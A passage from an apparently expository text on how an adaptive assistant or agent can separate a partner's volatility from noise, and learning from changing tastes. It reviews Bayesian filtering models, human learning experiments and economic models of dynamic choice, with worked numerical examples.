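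Some of this error arises because the method reduces the sequence to two numbers. A maximum-likelihood estimate uses the full sequence and lowers the large-sample standard error of the volatility from about 2.9 to about 1. That is still as large as the volatility itself, and halving it would take about 75 differences. So after 20 edits, an assistant's estimate of how changeable a user is will depend heavily on what it assumed beforehand, for instance from the histories of other users.

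### Estimating both at once

Piray and Daw's model estimates the hidden quantity, the volatility $v$ and the stochasticity $s$ together, and lets all three change over time. No exact solution is available, so they use a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guesses and gives more weight to those that predict well. Each guess, or particle, has a value for $v$, a value for $s$ and its own Kalman filter, and about a hundred particles are enough.

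When an observation arrives, the program first nudges every pair at random, since the true values may have changed. It then reweights each particle by the probability that particle gave the observation, which depends on its estimate $m$ and total uncertainty $w + v + s$. Each particle then updates its estimate with its own learning rate, and the model's overall estimate is the weighted average of these estimates. Whenever a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies the high-weight particles and drops the low-weight ones.

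Two particles may both estimate that a partner wants about 200 words, one with high volatility and low stochasticity and the other with the reverse. If their total uncertainty is equal, a sudden edit to 150 words is equally probable under both, so their relative weight does not change. However, the high-volatility particle's estimate moves most of the way to 150, while the other's stays near 200. The next edit then increases the relative weight of the particle whose estimate was closer. Evidence about the cause of a surprise therefore arrives mainly after the surprise, so an agent that must act immediately has to act without it.

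Piray and Daw tested the model on simulated data with every combination of low or high volatility (0.5 or 1.5) and low or high stochasticity (1 or 3). The model estimated both quantities correctly, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity. A Kalman filter given the true values would settle at a learning rate of 0.69 when only volatility was high and 0.33 when only stochasticity was high. The rate would be 0.50 whether both were low or both were high, although the observations are three times as variable when both are high.

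The model also explains why an unpredictable history sped up adaptation in one animal experiment and slowed it in another. Rats that had come to expect a mild shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if a few trials without shock came in between. But animals that had received food after a signal only half the time took longer to stop responding once the food ended than animals that had always received it. In the model, a sudden break after a stable stretch raises the estimate of volatility, which speeds up adaptation, while irregularity from the beginning raises the estimate of stochasticity, which slows it.

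### Blaming the wrong source

When two causes can each produce the same evidence, support for one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. This reasoning goes wrong if an agent cannot consider one of the causes, because it then attributes all the evidence to the other.

Suppose volatility and stochasticity both start at 1, so the differences have a variance of 3 and the right learning rate is 0.62. If stochasticity rises to 4, the variance rises to 9 and the learning rate should fall to 0.39. But an agent that assumes stochasticity is still 1 and relies only on the variance infers a volatility of $9 - 2 = 7$ and raises its learning rate to 0.89. If volatility instead rises to 7 while stochasticity stays at 1, the variance is again 9, but the learning rate should rise to 0.89. An agent that assumes volatility is still 1 infers a stochasticity of 4 and lowers its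 learning rate to 0.39, so it also adjusts in the wrong direction.

Piray and Daw found the same reversals when they disabled one half of their model, and they argue that brain damage can have this effect. In one experiment, a change in how often a tone followed a light made healthy rats respond more quickly to new evidence, but made rats with damage to the central amygdala respond more slowly. The model reproduces this if it holds volatility low and constant. The reversal favours their account because a general loss of the ability to adjust would only have removed the effect, though they accept that many of the individual results they simulate may have other explanations.

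An assistant can be built with the same defect. Suppose it can estimate the hazard rate but has to assume the 80% figure. If a user always prefers short replies but picks them only 60% of the time, the assistant will infer that the user's preference keeps flipping.

### When the hazard rate is unknown

With picks in place of word counts, the variance no longer helps, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. The order of the picks still does. If the preference flips with probability $h$ per turn and the user picks against it with probability $\varepsilon$, two picks $k$ turns apart agree with probability

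$$\tfrac12\left[1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^2(1-2h)^k\right]$$

A user with a hazard rate of 5% who picks against their preference 20% of the time repeats the previous pick 66% of the time. A user with a hazard rate of 25% who picks against their preference 10% of the time also repeats the previous pick 66% of the time, so the agent can't distinguish the two by comparing neighbouring picks, however many it collects. It can distinguish them by comparing picks two turns apart, which agree 65% of the time for the first user and 58% for the second.

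An agent can combine the evidence from all the gaps by considering many pairs of $h$ and $\varepsilon$ at once. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) does this with a fixed grid of pairs. The method keeps a separate belief about the preference for each pair and updates it in the usual two steps. After every observation, it multiplies each pair's weight by the probability of that observation under the pair, then rescales the weights. The overall belief is the weighted average of the beliefs under each pair.

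The table shows the method applied to two sequences of thirteen picks, each with ten short and three long. The four candidate pairs start with equal weight. The long picks come at the end of one sequence and are the fourth, eighth and twelfth picks in the other.

| Hazard rate | Picks against preference | Weight if the long picks come last | Weight if they are scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 19% | 5% |
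| 0.01 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 69% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 7% | 31% |

When the long picks come last, the assistant puts 88% of the weight on the pairs with little noise and sees only a 5% chance that the user still prefers short replies. When the long picks are scattered, it puts 91% of the weight on the noisy pairs and sees a 93% chance that the user prefers short replies.

Both sequences are more informative about the noise than about the hazard rate. In the scattered case, the lower hazard rate is favoured by only about two to one. Every pick gives some information about noise, but information about the hazard rate comes mostly from switches, which are rare. At a hazard rate of 5%, even an agent that could see each switch directly would expect only about five in a hundred turns, and its estimate of the rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

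### How well people separate the two

In experiments on this problem, the person is the agent and the changing partner is usually a computer program. Fang and Piray had 2,532 people play an online game in which an unseen bird drops bags of coins and the player moves a bucket to catch them. The bird wanders (volatility), and the wind blows the bags off course (stochasticity). Four blocks combined high and low levels of each, and players had to work out the levels from where the bags landed. Fang and Piray measured the learning rate directly, as the distance a player moved the bucket after a miss divided by the size of the miss.

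On average, people adjusted their learning rates in the right directions, raising them in the high-volatility blocks and lowering them in the high-stochasticity ones. Both effects were far too consistent to be chance. In a second experiment, 723 of the players returned for two games with yes-or-no outcomes, one about seeking treasure and the other about avoiding jellyfish, and the same pattern appeared in both. This evidence is less direct because the researchers could not calculate learning rates from yes-or-no choices alone, so they estimated them by fitting the grid model to each player.

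The averages hide large differences between people. Fang and Piray sorted the bird-game players using thresholds from an earlier sample of 643. Of the 2,532 players, 526 clearly adjusted correctly to both volatility and stochasticity. Another 349 responded correctly to volatility but raised their learning rates when stochasticity was high, and 315 responded correctly to stochasticity but lowered their learning rates when volatility was high. Explaining away predicts both reversals. More than half of the players fitted none of these three groups. Each player's classification depends on four estimated learning rates, so sampling error may have put some people in the wrong group. Having the same people play the game again would show how stable the groups are.

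Piray and Daw also predicted that anxious people would tend to mistake noise for change. Players who made this mistake scored higher on anxiety and depression than those who mistook change for noise ($p = 0.023$). Across the whole sample, however, anxiety and depression were unrelated to how people adjusted to stochasticity. They were associated with higher learning rates overall. The theory also predicts this, but it could have other causes.

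*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) reports a different result from an experiment designed to make volatility and noise hard to distinguish. Seventy people chose repeatedly between two shapes, each of which won and lost them up to a pound. In volatile blocks, the average amounts jumped between a low level (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75 pence) every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, the amounts varied around their average with a standard deviation of 35 pence, compared with 5 pence in the other blocks. High volatility and high noise therefore produced a similar range of amounts, and participants could tell them apart only by the order in which the amounts appeared.

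Learning rates rose with volatility, as expected, but noise had no consistent effect. When volatility was low, people even raised their learning rates in response to noise. The effect of volatility depended on the noise, and was not statistically significant in the noisy blocks ($p = 0.29$). So although people usually update faster when the world is more changeable, they may not do so when noise is large enough to hide the changes.

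Pulcu and Browning explain this with a model that estimates both noise and volatility but can represent each only at a few coarse levels. The model matched people's choices only when its scale was coarser for noise than for volatility, and it then classified many noisy trials as volatile. People adjusted correctly to both noise and volatility as the model estimated them. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had chosen the coarseness to fit the same choices. As a separate check, they measured people's pupils, which tend to widen as people revise their beliefs. The coarse model's noise estimates explained some variation in pupil size that a precise model did not, though the result was barely significant ($p = 0.04$).

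Noise lowered learning rates in the bird game but not here, and the instructions are one likely reason. Fang and Piray told players that the bird moved and that the wind was a separate disturbance, whereas Pulcu and Browning told people only that the better shape might change. The relative size of noise and change also matters. Pulcu and Browning point out that in earlier experiments where people did respond to noise, either the screen displayed the noise level or the noise was much smaller than the changes, with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 against jumps that averaged 100. The conflict may therefore be less about whether people can allow for noise than about how much help they need to recognise it, and an assistant watching a user's picks gets no such help.

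People might also produce some of these results without estimating volatility at all. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, propose that the learning rate depends directly on the size of the latest surprise. In their simplest version, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{(\text{prediction error})^2}{4\kappa}$$

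where $\kappa$ differs between people. At $\kappa = 0.25$, an error of 0.3 gives a learning rate of 0.09 and an error of 0.9 gives 0.81. Volatile blocks contain more large errors, so someone using this rule would have a higher average learning rate in them while keeping no record of how often things change.

The weakness of such a rule is that it responds as strongly to a single outlier as to a real change. Ikwunne and colleagues allow for this by letting $\kappa$ rise with the noise in the environment, but then the person has to estimate the noise, which is half of the problem the rule was meant to avoid. With $\kappa$ fixed, a surprise of a given size produces the same response after a calm history as after an erratic one, while joint estimation predicts a larger response after the calm one.

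### An adviser who may stop helping

Unlike the source of the observations in these games, the partner in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) has intentions. The study paired 32 men as players and advisers. On each of 192 trials, the player bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser had a tip about the outcome that was right 80% of the time, and held up a card to recommend a colour.

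Correct bets raised the player's score, and the player earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one for finishing above 115. The adviser earned a large bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. He therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead once the player reached 35, and to help again if the player got past 50. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but they did not know what the incentives were.

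The researchers compared twelve models of how players used the advice. The best had three levels: whether the present advice is correct, the adviser's current tendency to help ($x_2$), and the volatility of that tendency ($x_3$). The tendency takes a random step each trial, and the volatility level sets the variance of the step:

$$x_2^{(t)} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(x_2^{(t-1)},\ e^{\kappa x_3^{(t)} + \omega}\right)$$

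Here $\omega$ sets a constant rate of change, and $\kappa$ (unrelated to the $\kappa$ above) sets how strongly the volatility level alters it. When a player's estimate of volatility rises, so does his learning rate about the adviser. The analysis gave a 78% probability that this model best describes a randomly chosen player, compared with about 2% for a model that uses the advice and pie chart in the same way but has a fixed learning rate. Players also followed their beliefs less consistently when they thought the adviser's intentions were unstable. Eight times during the game, the experimenters asked players whether the adviser was being helpful, misleading or uninformative, and the model's estimates matched their answers.

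Players were right on 73% of trials, although they gave the advice less weight than the pie chart. In a control task, blindfolded advisers drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. A three-level model again did better than the simpler ones, so people seem to track volatility whether or not intentions cause it. But players relied on the cards even less than on deliberate advice, and were right on only 64% of trials.

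The game gives weaker evidence on whether players could tell a changeable adviser from a merely unreliable one. Nine of the sixteen advisers changed strategy with their incentives and four helped throughout. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start, and their advice was right only 56% of the time. For one player with such an adviser, the fitted model showed volatility rising throughout the game, although the adviser was consistently uninformative. The model has no separate estimate of stochasticity to account for random advice, so the error may come from the model rather than the player.

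A later version of the game has the same difficulty. Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, showed 43 people recordings of advice from the original face-to-face game over 170 trials, with a long volatile phase between two stretches of steady, helpful advice. They note that they could not vary volatility and stochasticity independently, because the recordings contain whatever inconsistencies the real advisers had. The best model again had three levels, but its volatility estimate drifted towards a resting level specific to each person. Participants again gave the advice less weight than the pie chart. But the main comparison included only versions of the three-level model, so it did not test again whether people need to track volatility at all.

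Charlton and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain. The response to outcomes in the first stable phase differed from the response in both the volatile phase and the stable phase that followed, and those two later phases did not differ from each other. If the response tracked volatility alone, it should have returned to its earlier level once the adviser became dependable again. It may instead reflect fatigue, practice or lingering suspicion.

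How well the game can measure an individual is also uncertain. The 2014 study linked players' fitted values to their scores on an empathy questionnaire, but it had only sixteen players. Charlton and colleagues simulated players with known values to check whether the fitting procedure could recover them. It recovered four of the seven values in every simulation and the other three, including $\kappa$, moderately well. The estimates of $\kappa$ and $\omega$ were also strongly correlated (0.77), so the procedure can't fully distinguish a player who responds strongly to volatility from one who simply updates fast. Recovery in simulations sets an upper limit on reliability, and only retesting the same people could show whether their values stay similar.

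## Telling a partner who is learning from one whose tastes are changing

Once an agent has good evidence that its partner has changed, it must still work out whether the partner learned something or their tastes changed. Economists have studied this question mainly with shoppers, whose purchases leave long records. A shopper who switches brands may have developed new tastes, or may have discovered that the new brand suits the tastes they already had. *Preference Discovery* points out that people may not know their tastes until they have tried things.

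### Two models of a changing choice

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) treats learning and changing tastes as versions of one model. Let $u_t$ be how much more the user values a long reply than a short one at time $t$. The user knows $u_t$ and picks the long reply whenever $u_t$ is positive, while the observer sees only the pick. The model assumes the user never picks by mistake, so a stray pick counts as a brief change in $u_t$.

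In the general version, which they call evolving utility, $u_t$ can follow any random process. In the learning version, the user has a fixed taste $\tilde u$ but does not fully know it, and acts on the best estimate available:

$$u_t = \mathbb E[\tilde u \mid F_t]$$

where $F_t$ stands for everything the user knows at time $t$. Learning is therefore a special case of evolving utility. Some patterns of choice can rule learning out, but none can show that a user's tastes stayed fixed, because evolving utility can reproduce anything a learner does.

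A single choice from each user can't even rule out learning. If 40% of users pick the long reply, then $u_t$ is positive for 40% of them, whether $u_t$ is a settled taste or an estimate of one. Offering different users different sets of replies doesn't help, because any variation in tastes across users could equally be variation in their estimates. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, finds the same in a richer model where people are also unsure of facts. There too, the two versions can be told apart only when the observer follows people over time.

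### What repeated choices add

Frick and colleagues illustrate this with shoppers who choose between brands $x$ and $y$ in two successive periods. Suppose 60% choose $x$ at first and 40% choose $y$. In the second period, 46% of those who started with $y$ choose $y$, as do 36% of those who started with $x$. Most shoppers in both groups choose $x$ the second time, but a shopper's first choice still helps to predict the second.

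These shoppers show consumption inertia, because some of those who chose $y$ over $x$ do so again. They also show consumption persistence, because $y$ is more popular among people who chose it before than among people who didn't. Frick and colleagues prove that persistence corresponds to tastes that tend to stay near where they were. Inertia corresponds to learning, in that when people choose only what to consume today, their choices fit the learning model if and only if inertia holds for every pair of options. This is because a shopper who expects $y$ to be better can't be certain of finding out that it is worse. If they were, they would already expect it to be worse.

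Inertia is a weak condition, however, and the shoppers' figures fit both changing tastes and learning. Perhaps each shopper keeps their old taste with probability 10% and otherwise draws a new one, which favours $x$ with probability 60%. This gives exactly the 46% and 36% above. Alternatively, perhaps nobody's taste changed. The shoppers who started with $y$ might have expected it to be worth 1.76 cents more to them than $x$. After trying both, 46% found that $y$ was worth 5 cents more, and 54% found that it was worth 1 cent less. These differences average 1.76 cents, as they should if the shoppers judged their own uncertainty correctly. A similar explanation works for the shoppers who started with $x$.

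Even shoppers who drew a new taste every period would satisfy the condition, since 40% of those who chose $y$ would choose it again by chance. In the two-brand case, the choices are inconsistent with learning only if every shopper who chose $y$ later switches to $x$. The condition also concerns shares of a large population whose members all follow the same process. An assistant with one user sees a single history, so it has to assume that other users are similar before it can reason about shares.

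Inertia applies to pairs of options because, with three, a learner can abandon a first choice completely. For example, a user may know that they will love either very short or very long replies and hate the other kind, but not know which, so they might pick medium replies as a compromise. Once they find out, they will never again pick medium when offered all three lengths, even though their tastes haven't changed. An assistant that saw only the picks could easily mistake this for a change in taste.

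Frick and colleagues also derive a condition that holds in both versions of the model. Suppose a third brand, $z$, is added in the first period and takes customers only from $y$. The people who choose $x$ are then the same people as before, so their later choices should not change. If they do change, seeing $z$ must have affected them, which neither learning about a fixed taste nor an independently changing taste explains.

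A stronger test of learning is to have people commit to their choices in advance. Suppose a user must decide now how long this week's and next week's reports will be, and can choose short for both, long for both, or short followed by long. A learner never picks the mixed plan, barring ties. If they expect to prefer short reports this week, they also expect, on average, to prefer them next week, so short for both is better. If they expect to prefer long ones, long for both is better. A user who knows that their taste for detail is growing would pick short followed by long. Frick and colleagues call the condition that rules out the mixed plan stationary consumption preference, and prove that it is exactly what separates learning from evolving utility when people can choose such plans.

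The test requires the user to commit now, because a learner who could wait until next week to decide would prefer to wait, as they might know more by then. The reports also have to be alike in everything but length. A student who orders short notes for an exam week and long ones for the week after may be doing so because their timetable is changing, not their tastes.

### Why learning and drift can look the same

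A user whose taste moves at random, with no tendency in either direction, would also reject the mixed plan, because their best forecast of next week's taste is this week's. The commitment test can't distinguish such a user from a learner, and neither can any pattern of choices over a fixed number of turns.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given what is known now, equals its present value. A learner's estimate of their own taste has this property:

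$$\mathbb E[u_{t+1}\mid F_t] = \mathbb E\big[\,\mathbb E[\tilde u\mid F_{t+1}]\,\big|\,F_t\big] = \mathbb E[\tilde u\mid F_t] = u_t$$

A learner can expect to change their mind, but not in any particular direction. A user who expected to like long replies more next week would already like them more now.

The converse can be derived from the same definitions. Suppose a user's taste $v_t$ really does change over the turns $0, 1, \dots, T$, and that it is a martingale, as a random walk is. Now imagine a second user with a fixed taste $\tilde u$ equal to the first user's final taste, $v_T$, who receives the information $F_t$ that the first user has at each turn. The second user's estimate at time $t$ is

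$$\mathbb E[\tilde u\mid F_t] = \mathbb E[v_T\mid F_t] = v_t$$

so both users make the same choice at every turn. The first has drifted and the second has gradually found out what they liked all along. More data of the same kind won't help, since the argument works for any finite $T$, although the imagined fixed taste will be different for each $T$.

The derivation requires utilities at different times to be on the same scale. Multiplying all of a user's utilities by ten on one day changes none of that day's choices, but it can change whether the utilities form a martingale over time. Frick and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that everyone always ranks two particular outcomes the same way, so the better one can always have utility 1 and the worse one utility 0. They consider this assumption harmless when money is among the outcomes, since people prefer more of it. The observer could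 then measure $u_t$ by how much the user would pay for a long reply, provided that money always matters equally to the user.

Knowing how strongly people prefer something also makes the test stricter. Suppose every shopper in the two-brand example would pay exactly 1 cent extra for the brand they currently prefer. Shoppers who start with $y$ value it at 1 cent more than $x$, but in the next period they value it, on average, at 0.08 cents less than $x$. Their valuations are not a martingale, so these shoppers are not learning about a fixed taste in the way the model describes. The learning model fitted the choices only because they show which brand a shopper preferred and not by how much.

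### What can break the tie

A trend in a user's taste is evidence against learning if the user can predict it. If users come to like long replies a little more every month, and know that they will, their taste is not a martingale. An observer who knows more than the user may still be able to predict how a learning user's taste will change, because the martingale property depends on what the user knows. If most new users wrongly take long replies for padding, an assistant with experience of earlier users can predict that the next one will come to like them, although that user is learning and can't predict it. A trend across many users therefore shows either that tastes are drifting or that people began with mistaken expectations.

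Predictable reversals count against learning for the same reason. A student who wants short replies every exam week and long ones afterwards is not learning about a fixed taste each time. The agent needs to see the cycle several times before using this evidence, because a learner who gets good news and then bad can easily reverse once.

An agent can also look at how users' choices change after they receive information at a known time. Suppose the assistant tells a randomly chosen half of its users that long replies include worked steps. If those users start picking long replies more often and the others don't, the message had an effect, and the users who changed presumably hadn't known about the worked steps. This assumes that the message didn't change anyone's tastes. Users who already know exactly what each kind of reply contains have little left to learn, so if their choices keep changing,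 a change of taste becomes more likely.

Outcomes also provide evidence. In Duraj's model, the observer sees each choice and what followed from it. In one of his examples, an employer hires candidates from one group more often than equally able candidates from another. The employer may wrongly expect the second group to do worse, or may care about the group itself, and the hiring rates alone look similar in both cases. Records of how hired candidates performed help distinguish the mistaken belief from the taste. However, the method requires a great deal of data, including the frequency of each choice and outcome after every possible history. An assistant has far less data and often can't see how well a reply served the user.

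Finally, a learner's initial uncertainty limits how much their best guess can move. If a user's best guess of their own ideal length is a martingale, the variances of its successive steps add up, and for a learner the total can't exceed the variance of their initial belief. The ideal length of the user from earlier moves by about 10 words from one draft to the next, so it typically moves 100 words over 100 drafts and 200 words over 400. To explain the same movement as learning, the agent has to suppose that the user's initial belief about their own ideal had a standard deviation of at least 100 words in the first case and 200 in the second, which is unlikely for someone who has written reports for twenty years.

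### Testing whether a partner's beliefs move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this limit into a statistical test for stated probabilities that a fixed claim is true. In the reply example, the assistant might ask a user from time to time how likely they would be to prefer long replies after thoroughly trying both long and short ones. If the user's tastes are fixed, this question has one right answer, which the user is gradually learning.

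Write $\pi_t$ for the user's answer at time $t$. Augenblick and Rabin define movement as the sum of squared changes, and uncertainty as $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is greatest at 0.5 and zero when the person is certain:

$$M = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2, \qquad R = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

For someone who revises beliefs correctly, the expected values of $M$ and $R$ are equal, whatever information arrives. To see why, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement over one step. The squared terms cancel, leaving

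$$(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

The first factor is known at time $t$, and the second has an expected value of zero because correct beliefs are a martingale. So if the person ends up certain, their expected total movement equals their initial uncertainty. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 has an expected movement of 0.25, whether they learn the truth in one step or a thousand.

Now suppose the user's answers are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The movement is

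$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.57$$

more than twice the initial uncertainty of 0.25. And after all this the user is hardly any more certain, since uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. A user whose taste kept switching, and who answered according to what they liked at the time, could easily give such answers.

A learner could give them too. A learner's movement is never negative and its expected value is at most 0.25, so the chance that it reaches 0.57 is at most $0.25/0.57$, or 44%. The true chance may be much lower, but this limit is too high to rule out learning. For a learner who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain, Augenblick and Rabin first show that the chance of movement above 5 is at most 5%. They then lower this cutoff to 2.69 and, with a longer proof, to about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the real cutoff is nearer 1.31. If the user kept swinging between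 0.8 and 0.4, their movement would pass 1.31 on the eighth swing and 2.07 on the thirteenth.

The exact path is rarer. A person who revises correctly moves from 0.5 to 0.8 at most 62.5% of the time, from 0.8 to 0.4 at most a third of the time, and from 0.4 back to 0.8 at most half the time. Multiplying these limits along the path gives a probability of at most 3.5%. This figure is not a fair test either, because nobody chose this path in advance and many others would have looked just as erratic.

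Combining many paths makes the test much more powerful. Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over all the steps and check whether the average differs from zero. Based on simulations, they suggest doing this only when total movement is at least 3, which would take six independent paths like the one above. An assistant could pool many users' answers this way, but it would then learn about the group rather than any one user.

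Slow drift is much harder to detect. If a user's answers rise from 0.5 to 1 in ten equal steps, the movement is only 0.025 while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The user's tastes might be changing gradually. Or the user might be learning, starting out worried that long replies will waste their time and becoming slightly more confident each day that none does. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, a politician who wins an election unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise a little each day without one, and if they started at 50%, they climb steadily to certainty half the time. They conclude that a single path can be consistent with correct revision however little it moves.

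Excess movement doesn't establish drift, even in a large sample, because people make mistakes when they revise their beliefs. Overreacting to new information produces excess movement, and so does giving too little weight to prior beliefs, at least when the bias is strong. Underreacting has the opposite effect and could hide drift. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters' estimates of the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. The forecasters' tastes had nothing to do with whether the events happened, so a similar excess in users' answers about long replies would be no reason to suspect drift.

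Careless answers also add movement. If each answer differs from the user's real belief by an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess is $2\sigma^2$ per step. To produce the whole excess of 0.56 in the example, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.26. Answers that far off would be very careless, but they may be possible for a question this odd.

### When the facts may be changing too

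Picks can also change because the replies get better or worse. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, study several people with fixed tastes who repeatedly choose between two options. Everyone has the same information about which option is currently better, but they differ in how sure they need to be before choosing it. Deb and Renou prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell whether the facts are changing or the people are learning about a fact that stays the same, because any choices that fit one account also fit the other.

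The proof constructs information that would explain the change in beliefs. Suppose people's choices suggest that their shared belief that long replies are better fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The replies may have got worse. If they did not, a rational person could still have moved from the first belief to the second after receiving news about nine times as likely if long replies are worse than if they are better. The observer never saw what news people received, so cannot rule this out. The construction works for any sequence of beliefs, however erratic, because it only has to show that the sequence is possible. The movement test is based on how often such sequences should occur, so it can reject some of them given enough data.

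The same model offers a way to detect changes in taste, although the hidden state in this result is a fact about the world. Suppose Ann and Ben share an account and read the same replies, and each picks long replies when they think those are good enough. One week Ann picks long and Ben picks short, and the next week they swap. Ann's switch implies that their shared opinion of long replies fell, and Ben's implies that it rose. It can't have done both, so either at least one of them changed how good a long reply has to be before they pick it, or one had information that the other lacked. Deb and Renou show that a swap like this is the only pattern their basic model excludes. The argument doesn't require Ann and Ben to revise their beliefs rationally, only to share them.

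They apply the idea to two employers who read the same job applications. The first invites a man to an interview and rejects a woman, and the second does the opposite with the same two applicants. If the employers share an opinion of the applicants and each applies a single standard to everyone, they can't reach these decisions. They can if each applies different standards to men and women. Similarly, an assistant could compare two colleagues' picks before and after the date it suspects one of them changed.

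The conclusion depends heavily on people sharing the same information. If there is no limit on what private information they can have, every pattern of choices is possible. Deb and Renou also consider an intermediate case in which people receive different news that always points the same way and differs only in strength. In that case, a swap between one period and the next rules out that people are learning about a fixed fact, but not that they are learning about a changing one. Whether an observer can tell learning from changing tastes therefore depends on what the observer may assume about people's information, which choices alone rarely reveal.

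### Stable differences that look like learning

Marketing researchers have long tried to measure how much shoppers learn, using panels that record the same households' purchases over months or years. They often model shoppers as trying a brand, revising their opinion of it and buying accordingly. But lasting differences between shoppers can look like learning.

Suppose half of an assistant's users prefer short replies and pick them 80% of the time, while the other half prefer long replies and pick short ones 20% of the time. Their tastes never change, and they learn nothing. The table shows how often users with different histories pick the short reply next.

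| Picks so far | Share who pick short next |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One short | 68% |
| Two short | 76% |
| Three short | 79% |

Each short pick makes it more likely that the user belonged to the first group from the start. A researcher who assumed that all users began with the same opinion would wrongly conclude that trying short replies teaches people to like them. If the researcher had asked everyone at the beginning which they preferred, and they had answered accurately, the pattern would disappear. Those who said "short" would pick short replies 80% of the time on every turn, whatever they had picked before.

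*Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* (Shin, Misra and Horsky, 2012) combined a survey of consumers' brand preferences with records of the same consumers' purchases. Without the survey answers, the model "vastly overstated" how much people learned about packaged consumer goods. Adding the answers significantly reduced the evidence of learning in the group overall and substantially changed the estimates of how individuals learned. The survey measures also predicted choices quite well.

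*Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* had already found a related error by combining surveys and purchase records. A standard model that inferred differences between people from their purchases alone underestimated the importance of brand preferences and overestimated loyalty, meaning the tendency to stay with a brand because one has bought it before. Adding survey answers about preferences improved the fit and the predictions. Models can therefore make this error even when they allow for differences between people.

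These results are a reason not to infer too much learning from repeated choices, but they don't show that people rarely learn. Shoppers have usually bought packaged goods for years before a panel begins, and their survey answers already reflect what they learned in that time. A person who has just started using an assistant has much more to learn. Shin and colleagues note that ignoring differences between people can also lead a researcher to underestimate learning.

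Buying a brand may also make a shopper more likely to buy it again out of habit, even if the purchase teaches them nothing. *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* (Kong, Dubé and Daljord, 2024) uses purchase panels to put upper and lower limits on this kind of loyalty while assuming little about the form of people's preferences. Further economic assumptions tighten the limits, as do instruments, which are outside influences on a choice that have no direct connection with the shopper's tastes. For instance, a temporary discount might lead someone to buy brand $y$ once. If they keep buying it at full price, the first purchase probably had an effect. That effect could be learning or habit if they had never tried $y$ before, but it is more likely to be habit if they already knew it well.

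Frick and colleagues leave such effects out of their main model, in which past choices reveal tastes but do not affect them. The model also excludes people who try something to find out whether they like it, such as the user who opened a long reply and discovered the worked steps. Frick and colleagues say their conditions can be adapted to these cases, provided the observer also records what each person consumed.

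*Learning Models*, a 2013 review, recommends measuring people's perceptions and expectations directly instead of inferring them from purchases. An assistant can do this by asking what the user expects a long reply to contain and, separately, how much they would want a reply with those contents. If only the first answer changes, the user has probably learned something about the replies. If only the second changes, their taste may have drifted, or they may have learned more about a taste they already had. Only users with plenty of experience of such replies can answer the second question reliably, so the ambiguity is greatest with new users.

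### What the agent should do differently

A user who is still learning can benefit from information. Suppose a user always picks short replies because they believe long ones are padding. An assistant that treats these picks as a settled taste will stop offering long replies, and the user will never find out that long replies include worked steps. Telling the user about the steps, or showing them one good example, could improve every later choice. The same message is of little use to a user who knows what long replies contain and has grown tired of them, because that user needs shorter replies.

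The two kinds of change also differ in how long they last. Suppose one user starts out unsure of their ideal length, with a standard deviation of 50 words, and each draft they read gives them an estimate of it with an error of about 100 words. Another user knows their ideal exactly, but it drifts by about 10 words per draft. The table shows how far each user's preferred length typically moves.

| Drafts | User who is learning | User whose taste drifts |
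|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 43 words | 35 words |
| 13 to 100 | 23 words | 94 words |

Over the first dozen drafts, the assistant should adapt at a similar speed to the learner and to the user whose tastes are changing. After that, it should respond less and less to each new edit from the learner, whose preference is settling, but keep adapting to the other user at a steady rate. An assistant that doesn't know which kind of user it has can reasonably start with a high learning rate and lower it only if the edits settle. Some learners will not settle completely, because once they have answered the large questions they may start to notice smaller ones, such as how long a reply takes to read.

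Old evidence also stays more useful when a partner was learning than when their tastes changed. Suppose a user chose short replies because they expected long ones to be padded. Those early choices still show that the user dislikes padding, so the assistant should keep it out of the long replies they now choose. To use the choices this way, the assistant has to keep track of what the user believed when they made them. If the user has instead come to enjoy digressions they used to hate, relying on the same early choices would lead the assistant to cut the digressions they now want.

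## What the agent cannot see

Suppose the assistant puts the long reply on top and the user opens it. The assistant can't see several things that affect what this pick implies about the user's taste. For each one, the table describes two users who would make the same pick.

| Hidden from the assistant | One user | Another user |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Likes detail | Likes short replies, but picked against that preference this time |
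| Knowledge and beliefs | Wants worked steps and knows the long reply has them | Wants a direct answer and wrongly thinks the short reply lacks one |
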